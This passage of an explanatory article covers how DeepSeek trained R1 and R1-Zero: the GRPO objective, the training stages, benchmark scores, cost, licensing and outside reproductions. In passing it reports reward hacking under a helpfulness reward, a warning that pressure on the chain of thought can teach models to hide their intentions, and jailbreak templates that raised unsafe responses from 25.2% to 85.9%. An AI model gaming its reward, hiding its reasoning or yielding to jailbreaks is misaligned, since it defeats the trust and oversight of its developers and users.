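| Wrong (−0.58) | 0.5 | min(−0.29, −0.46) = −0.46 | Nothing, since the attempt is already much less probable |
| Wrong (−0.58) | 1.5 | min(−0.87, −0.69) = −0.87 | Makes the attempt less probable |

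Because of the minimum, the update no longer changes a probability that has moved far enough in the right direction, but still applies the full correction to one that has moved in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that the untrained starting point was 0 and the best result was 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and the best alternative, a penalty on drifting from the old policy, scored 0.74. With neither, training lowered the average score to −0.39.

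DeepSeek used a much looser limit for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, setting ε to 10 so that a probability could grow elevenfold before clipping applied. It did not state the value for R1-Zero.

The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which is an earlier copy of itself. GRPO estimates the distance between the two as

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

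This is 0 if the two models give the text the same probability and positive otherwise. If the new model assigns twice the reference probability to some text, the value is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. If it assigns half, the value is about 0.31. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only for text sampled from the new model.

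R1-Zero's β of 0.001 makes the penalty for one such doubling about 0.0002, far smaller than an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty could slow changes to the model, but it did little to keep the model near its starting point over 10,400 steps.

Shao and colleagues originally wrote the objective token by token, giving each token its own ratio and averaging the terms over the length of the attempt. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), other researchers later criticized that averaging and the division by the standard deviation, and proposed variants such as Dr. GRPO and DAPO.

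### The second model that PPO needs

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but calculates the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt. An attempt that does better than predicted has a positive advantage.

For a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its task is also hard, because it has to judge an unfinished chain of thought when the only reward comes at the end. Guo and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this worse, because a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at the start. DeepSeek had a similar problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which also needed a model to judge partial solutions. DeepSeek could not train one that kept improving through the search.

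GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of all attempts at the same question. This average is cruder because it is the same at every token, but it doesn't require a second model.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a small model of its own, which had 16 billion parameters and used 2.4 billion per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but nearly matched GRPO when DeepSeek changed λ to 1.0.

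The reason for this sensitivity is probably in PPO's formula for the advantage at token *t*. Without a discount for later rewards, it is

$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the critic's prediction at that token and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward there, which is zero until the end. The final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of λ¹⁰⁰. For λ = 0.95 that is 0.6%, so most of a long chain depends on the critic's predictions and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. With λ = 1, the sum collapses to the final reward minus *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>). That is the numerator of GRPO's advantage, with the critic's prediction in place of the group mean, so it makes sense that the two algorithms then performed alike.

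The comparison covers one small model and one subject, and DeepSeek was testing its own algorithm. It supports DeepSeek's modest claim that GRPO needs less compute and less tuning than PPO, but it gives no reason to think that R1-Zero would have failed with PPO.

GRPO also keeps the drift penalty out of the reward, which may matter for long reasoning. PPO, as developers commonly apply it to language models, subtracts that penalty from the reward at every token. Guo and colleagues point out that the total penalty then grows with the length of the response, which may discourage the model from writing more.

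### Scores during training

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose through most of the training, but DeepSeek has published two different final scores. The January 2025 preprint gives 71.0% with one attempt per problem, and the Nature article gives 77.9%. OpenAI reported 74.4% for o1, which is between the two.

| Benchmark | Preprint, January 2025 | Nature, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% |
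| AIME 2024, majority vote | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gap on AIME is about two of the 30 problems. The preprint may have used a model from slightly earlier in training, but then the other scores would probably differ too, and two of them are identical to the decimal. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have repeated only some of the tests. Either way, the rise from 15.6% is far larger than the uncertainty about the final score.

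The model could also have memorised some test problems, because the 2024 AIME exams took place before DeepSeek stopped collecting text for the base model. DeepSeek filtered out any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, and took its mathematics training problems only from contests held before 2023. It acknowledges that the filter cannot catch paraphrases.

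R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. The MATH benchmark sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On level 4 it improved from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. One would expect this from GRPO, since every answer to a problem that the model always solves gets an advantage of zero.

### Longer answers and the word "wait"

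As the scores rose, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That is fair for most of the run, but DeepSeek intervened once, at about step 8,200, by doubling the maximum response length. Both response length and the AIME score then jumped.

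DeepSeek also counted how often the model wrote words that suggest reflection. The team merged three people's suggestions into a list of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

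Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. The counts are weaker evidence than they look because they aren't adjusted for response length, and a text several times as long will contain more of almost any common word. "But" and "however" also have many uses unrelated to checking. The spikes in "wait" began around the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, so the higher limit may account for some of them.

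The best-known example of reflection is a passage that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero was calculating the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarted from the original equation.

In the passage, the model reconsiders its approach, although nobody had given it examples to imitate during this training. The passage doesn't show that reconsidering helped, because the algebra before the interruption is correct, the new attempt opens with the same step, and the published excerpt stops before the answer. Researchers came to disagree about whether reinforcement learning created this habit or amplified one that the base model already had.

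### Mixed languages and poor readability

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward also did nothing to discourage it, since a solution with the right final answer received the same reward whether or not it switched languages.

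The model was also a poor general assistant. It was trained only on questions with checkable answers, and it did badly at writing and open-ended questions. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. DeepSeek-R1, which went through further training stages to fix these problems, scored 83.3%.

### Which base models it worked on

DeepSeek first tried the method on much smaller models, but neither a 7-billion-parameter model nor a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses got longer but tended to repeat themselves and did not become more accurate. The team then saw substantial gains with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. The smallest of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 training steps. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement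 learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised other researchers to use large models.

Another result in the same supplement complicates that advice. DeepSeek applied the method for about 10,000 steps to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had built for mathematics. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 exams, which did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore benefit, at least if pretraining has taught it enough mathematics to succeed occasionally. Alibaba released the base model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so the model could not have learned to reason from o1's published traces.

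## DeepSeek-R1: the full training pipeline, its cost and its missing parts

To turn R1-Zero's reasoning into a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it in four stages, alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Problem it addresses | Training material | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (fine-tuning) | Unreadable reasoning, and an unstable start to reinforcement learning | Thousands of cleaned-up chains of thought | Dev1 |
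| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Weak mathematics after the small cold start, and mixed languages | Checkable questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | Dev2 |
| Large fine-tuning | Fixed rules can't score writing or conversation | About 800,000 examples | Dev3 |
| Final reinforcement learning | Answers that are not yet helpful or safe enough | Checkable questions and general requests, with two reward models | R1 |

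### The cold start

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek said the cold start would make the model's reasoning easier to read and avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning from a base model. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature article of that September, it called the motivation "primarily product-driven". The supplement also explains how DeepSeek made the examples:

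1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied questions and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times.
2. Programs threw out attempts with wrong final answers, repetitive text or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some chains of thought in a natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their work to rewrite more, and people checked the results.
4. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, tidied the text and translated stray passages into the language of the question. It also wrote a clean solution to follow each chain, under instructions not to add any reasoning that was missing from the original.

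Programming problems needed more preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but neither contest site publishes its tests. DeepSeek therefore used an older model of its own to write programs that generated test inputs. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected the tests that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions.

Because of the rewriting, R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but acknowledges that it may make them trust the model too much. DeepSeek writes that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign of human-like intelligence.

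DeepSeek also preferred examples that included reflection and checking. R1 may have learned to check its work from these examples, so R1-Zero is the better model for studying whether reinforcement learning alone produces this behavior.

### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek next applied GRPO to checkable questions, as it had for R1-Zero, with one addition. To stop the model from mixing languages, it rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Leaving aside the format reward, an attempt scores

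$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A correct attempt scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1, so a wrong answer entirely in English cannot outscore a correct one in a mix of English and Chinese.

GRPO can still turn small differences in language into large updates. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, three entirely in English and one 90% in English. Their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.9. GRPO gives each English attempt an advantage of +0.58 and the mixed one −1.73. Under the accuracy reward alone, a single wrong answer among three correct ones would get the same −1.73.

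DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, which increasingly mixed languages during training without it. The reward kept the language of the chains of thought consistent. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the text more readable.

### The 800,000 examples

By this point Dev2 reasoned well, but it had practised only on questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek used it to write a much larger fine-tuning set. Dev2 produced several responses to each reasoning question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. For some of the new questions, a fixed rule could not reliably compare a response with the reference answer, so DeepSeek-V3 judged whether they matched. DeepSeek also discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks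 of code.

The remaining examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for these and had V3 write a chain of thought for some. Simple messages like "hello" got no chain. For the general examples, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user needs, including unstated needs. Annotators checked the results.

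| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The general examples make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its text, because reasoning examples are much longer. The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train the base model.

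DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set for two or three passes instead of continuing to train Dev2. Dev2 therefore influenced the final model only through the text it had generated. In effect, DeepSeek distilled an earlier version of R1 into the base model.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and reward hacking

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept scoring reasoning questions with fixed rules, and in the final 400 steps it added general requests scored by two trained reward models.

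To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order of the two responses varied at random, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one response was clearly better. It also made sure the preferred responses were not generally longer than the rejected ones. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the chain of thought as well. Two months after R1's release, OpenAI's researchers advised against putting this kind of training pressure on the chain of thought, because a model can learn to hide its intentions. DeepSeek published no test of whether R1's reasoning became less candid.

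The safety reward also did not make R1's chains of thought safe to show. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 scored 58% for safety with its chain of thought hidden but only 35% with it visible, both without DeepSeek's external safety filter. DeepSeek blames the poor results largely on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because its earlier experiment had led to reward hacking, with programming scores falling as the helpfulness reward rose. For tasks with no reliable check, it used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It describes longer training on such tasks as an open problem.

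### What each stage changed

The table combines stage-by-stage scores from the Nature article and its supplement. LiveCodeBench tests programming at three levels of difficulty, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and AlpacaEval has a language model judge answers to general requests. R1-Zero is a separate model, included for comparison.

| Test (%) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
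| LiveCodeBench, easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 solved twice as many hard programming problems as R1-Zero. Of the three stages after the cold start, reasoning reinforcement learning helped most, adding about seven points. The large fine-tuning added three points and the final stage added one. DeepSeek writes that every stage significantly improved results on complex coding problems, but the large fine-tuning did not improve results on medium ones.

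Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero but far above the base model's 15.6%. DeepSeek attributes the shortfall against R1-Zero to the small cold-start set. A few thousand good examples taught the model most of the skill, although DeepSeek first needed R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning to produce them.

R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond's science questions and on China's national high-school mathematics olympiad, where it scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced performance. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw chains of thought may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors".

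The final stage raised R1's score by 25 points on AlpacaEval and by 17 on Arena-Hard, a similar test. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness model on V3's judgments, using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so R1 was trained with a judge much like the ones in these tests. Human votes give better support. In the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025.

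At its release, R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and contest programming but worse at recalling facts. It scored 30.1% on the factual questions in SimpleQA, while o1 scored 47.0%. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 averaged 12.0. These close scores make it unlikely that memorised test problems explain most of R1's success.

### Two methods that DeepSeek abandoned

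DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, which many outsiders had expected to find in o1. It objected that the steps a process reward model scores are hard to define and label, and that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek accepted the risk of hacking when training for helpfulness, where it had no fixed check to use instead. It did have fixed checks for mathematics and code, so the extra computation a process reward model required brought little benefit there.

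For the tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning with tags. A search program then looked for correct answers, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each partial solution was. DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero had learned board games.

The search ran into two difficulties. Because text can continue in so many ways, DeepSeek capped the number of continuations the program could try at each step. If none of them led to a solution, the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second difficulty was that the value model guided every step, so its mistakes lowered the quality of the solutions both models were supposed to learn from.

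This account is useful because it comes from a team that wanted the methods to work, but it is weak experimental evidence because DeepSeek gave no scores, model sizes or compute budgets for either attempt. DeepSeek said that it made both attempts early in R1's development and that their failure does not show that the methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

DeepSeek objected to using search for training, but it found that tree search with an already trained value model could improve answers. It also found that a majority vote among 64 answers raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

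### The distilled models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples, without applying reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
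| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| o1-mini, for comparison | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% |

The smallest model, which can run on an ordinary laptop, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much worse on science and programming. Long reasoning therefore did not make up for everything a small model lacks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's table, although DeepSeek wrote in the preprint that this model beat GPT-4o "across the board".

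DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn as much from direct reinforcement learning as from distillation by comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the distilled version scored 72.6%. The distilled version also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

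The advice is sound for anyone who already has a strong teacher. The comparison is less useful for judging the two methods in general, because the distilled model benefited from the computation DeepSeek had used to train a teacher about 20 times its size. Developers can also combine the methods. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning brought "significant further gains" to the distilled models, but it published no scores and left this for others to explore.

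### The $294,000 figure

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in the Nature supplement. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The calculation is easy to reproduce:

| Item | Calculation | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips × 198 hours | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips × 80 hours | 40,960 | $81,920 |
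| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

DeepSeek rounds these totals to 147,000 hours and $294,000. It describes the R1 run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", although four full days would be 96 hours. Using 96 hours would raise the total cost only to about $311,000.

What the figure leaves out matters much more. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American, whose subheading nevertheless says that the company made R1 for $300,000. The reasoning training added only about 5% to the cost of the base model. DeepSeek's table also has no entries for:

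- preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips
- the failed attempts with process rewards and tree search
- the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-32B and the training of the six distilled models
- salaries, including the annotators' pay

The figure is best read as the cost of repeating the successful runs on rented chips, for someone who already has the base model and knows exactly what to do, and it is credible as that. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts at problems, so each attempt cost about four cents, including its share of the parameter updates.

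### What DeepSeek added for Nature

Anyone could download R1 from the day of its release, but the preprint left out many details needed to repeat the training. The Nature article and its supplement supplied many of them.

| Part | January 2025 | Added in September 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | "Thousands" of examples, and several ways of collecting them | The procedure and some of the prompts | The exact number and the full set |
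| Questions for reinforcement learning | Subject areas | Approximate numbers and types, with samples | The full set and its detailed sources |
| Training settings | The algorithm, without its settings | Learning rates, attempts per question, the clipping limit for R1 | The number of steps in the reasoning stage |
| The 800,000 examples | The split between reasoning and other tasks | Counts by subject, with samples | The full set |
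| Reward models | A brief description | How DeepSeek labelled the data and trained the models | The reward models themselves |
| Intermediate versions | Nothing | Scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 | Their weights |
| Cost | Nothing | The $294,000 calculation | The cost of failed and preparatory work |
| Software | Nothing on the training system | A description of the system | The training code |

Some of the new numbers are inconsistent. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 with checkable answers. DeepSeek may have used a different set for R1-Zero or counted the passes in another way. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without the data.

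DeepSeek describes how its system generates attempts, scores them and updates the model, and how it moves models in and out of the chips' memory between those tasks. Without the training code, however, another team would have to build all of this itself before it could train a model of R1's size.

### The licence

In its release note of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 a "fully open-source model". It released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. This was simpler than the licensing of V2 and V3, which had a separate licence for the model, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* The contributor added that using the MIT licence did not by itself make R1 open-source AI.

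R1 therefore has open weights but is not fully open. In an entry dated December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index likewise found no training code and no datasheet, a standard document describing where a dataset came from. Its verdict that the fine-tuning data is "not specified or documented" is too harsh, because it overlooks the Nature article published three months earlier.

### Reactions to the peer review

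R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that this was a "very welcome precedent", because outsiders struggle to judge a system's risks if its developer keeps the process secret. The referees asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. They also got DeepSeek to add technical details and tone down language that made the model sound human, though the paper kept the "aha moment".

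Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. But he doubted that R1's chains of thought explain how it reaches its answers. The training rewarded dead ends along with useful steps, so he considered it strange to conclude that the model had learned something about the process. DeepSeek's admission that it engineered R1's conversational style adds to this concern, since users may mistake a friendly first-person narrative for a faithful record of its reasoning.

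*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a later commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* by a researcher on AI governance, was more critical. It points out that DeepSeek disclosed how many problems it used but not exactly where they came from, how it collected them, or whether they raised bias or copyright issues. It recommends mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

The criticism of the data is justified. Other researchers can't check the quality of the 395,285 mathematics examples from a count alone, or trace an odd behavior in R1 back to its source. But the author exaggerates in claiming that the article's main text covers the training data in a single sentence, since its methods section describes the data for both reward models in some detail.

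The author also objects that DeepSeek's safety tests were static, while real attackers adapt. When DeepSeek tested R1 with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service, the share under attack was 4.3%, largely because the system refused 87.3% of the requests. The downloadable weights don't include that filter. DeepSeek published the prompt it uses to review risky conversations and advised developers to build a similar system, but the licence doesn't require them to.

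## Independent reproductions and what they corrected

Within weeks of R1's release, outside groups were trying to repeat its results. Some fine-tuned existing models on chains of thought that R1 had written, as DeepSeek had done for its distilled models. This could test what DeepSeek said about distillation, but not whether R1's own training works as described, because it required R1 as a teacher. Other groups could test that training because they repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and they ran into problems that the January preprint had not mentioned.

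### Training on R1's traces

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed to rebuild DeepSeek's whole pipeline in public, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The project released a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four chains of thought generated by R1. Zhang and colleagues report that training on a subset of 94,000 problems produced better models than training on the full set, perhaps because the other problems were easier.

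OpenThoughts collected 114,000 R1 traces in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. According to Ji and colleagues, its 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size with 14% as many examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) later extended the project into a study of data recipes, *OpenThoughts*.

The smallest datasets attracted the most attention. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on one trace per question from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A second version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Another project, LIMO, used 817 examples.

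The results are easiest to compare for models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | Yes |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50%, or 57% with forced extra reasoning | Yes |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek's distillation set | 800,000 | 72.6% | No |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | Yes |

Increasing the number of examples from about 1,000 to 79,000 raised the score by at least 16 points, but increasing it to 1.4 million added nothing. The comparison is rough because some teams started from the base model, others started from a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, and Light-R1 kept only problems that a small reasoning model often failed. The choice of teacher seems to matter more than adding further examples. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model of the same size on 100,000 traces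 from their own, much larger model and reached 78.4%.

These projects confirmed that distillation works, even without DeepSeek's unpublished examples. Their scores deserve some caution, though, because among the projects Zhang and colleagues compared, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported properly removing test problems from their training data.

s1 also supplied something that outsiders had wondered about since o1: a simple way to control how long a model reasons. If the model goes over its limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains. If it tries to stop early, the program appends the word "Wait" and the model carries on. Muennighoff and colleagues call this budget forcing. It raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, which is about two problems out of 30. OpenAI may have varied o1's test-time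 compute in some other way, but anyone could now draw a similar plot for an open model.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the cheapest attempts. Its developers spent less than $30 training a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and logic puzzles until it began to correct itself. The experiment made the method easy to try, but these puzzles are much simpler than competition mathematics.

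Other groups worked on a larger scale. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same simple recipe to ten base models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the 32-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR combined the two methods by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) are best known for their corrections to GRPO, but each also produced a strong model.

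| Project | Starting model | Problems | Compute | AIME 2024 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3 billion parameters | Arithmetic and logic puzzles | Under $30 | Not its aim | Code |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models, 0.5 to 32 billion | About 8,000 per model | 8,192 attempts per step | 27.2% (Qwen2.5-32B) | Code and models |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion | 129,000 | 1,200 steps of 8,192 attempts | 48.1% (32 billion) | Weights, data and code |
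| DeepScaleR | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 40,000 | About 3,800 A100 chip-hours | 43.1% | Weights, data and code |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Harder part of the MATH training set | 216 A100 chip-hours | 43.3% | Weights and code |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | About half of DeepSeek's training steps | 50% | Data and code |

Not all these scores are directly comparable. SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 40.0% of the AIME problems in a single run but 24.0% on average over 32 runs. Liu and colleagues report 43.3% for the same base model, which is exactly 13 problems out of 30, so their score may also come from a single run. The scores for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero are averages over 32 and 16 attempts, respectively.

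Open-Reasoner-Zero is the most direct test of DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues got 48.1%, 92.2% and 55.5% on the same benchmarks. They call this superior performance, but the lead on AIME is a third of one problem, so it is fairer to say they matched DeepSeek. The result is still important because anyone can inspect the data and code behind it.

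The open project's claim to have needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps is less impressive than it sounds, because its steps were probably much larger. Each step used 64 attempts at each of 128 questions, so 1,200 steps come to about 9.8 million attempts. R1-Zero's steps used 512 attempts each. If DeepSeek used the same number for its 32-billion-parameter run, the roughly 10,000 steps in that run come to about 5 million attempts, or about half as many as the open project made.

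The project also showed how much the choice of training problems matters. Training on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set soon stopped raising scores, while a larger and more varied set kept raising them. For the last 100 steps, Hu and colleagues trained the model only on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

SimpleRL-Zoo tested whether the method works outside the Qwen family. The table gives scores before and after training for six of its ten models. The first score column averages six mathematics tests, and the second averages 32 attempts at each AIME problem.

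| Base model | Six tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

Every model improved, but the small models from other families improved almost entirely on easier problems. This fits DeepSeek's finding that two of its own small models made no meaningful progress on AIME. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the hardest third of their data, its answers got longer but no more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B did worse when trained on the easiest data. Using 32 attempts per question instead of eight raised Mistral Small's accuracy by about six points after 100 steps, while one or four attempts made training unstable.

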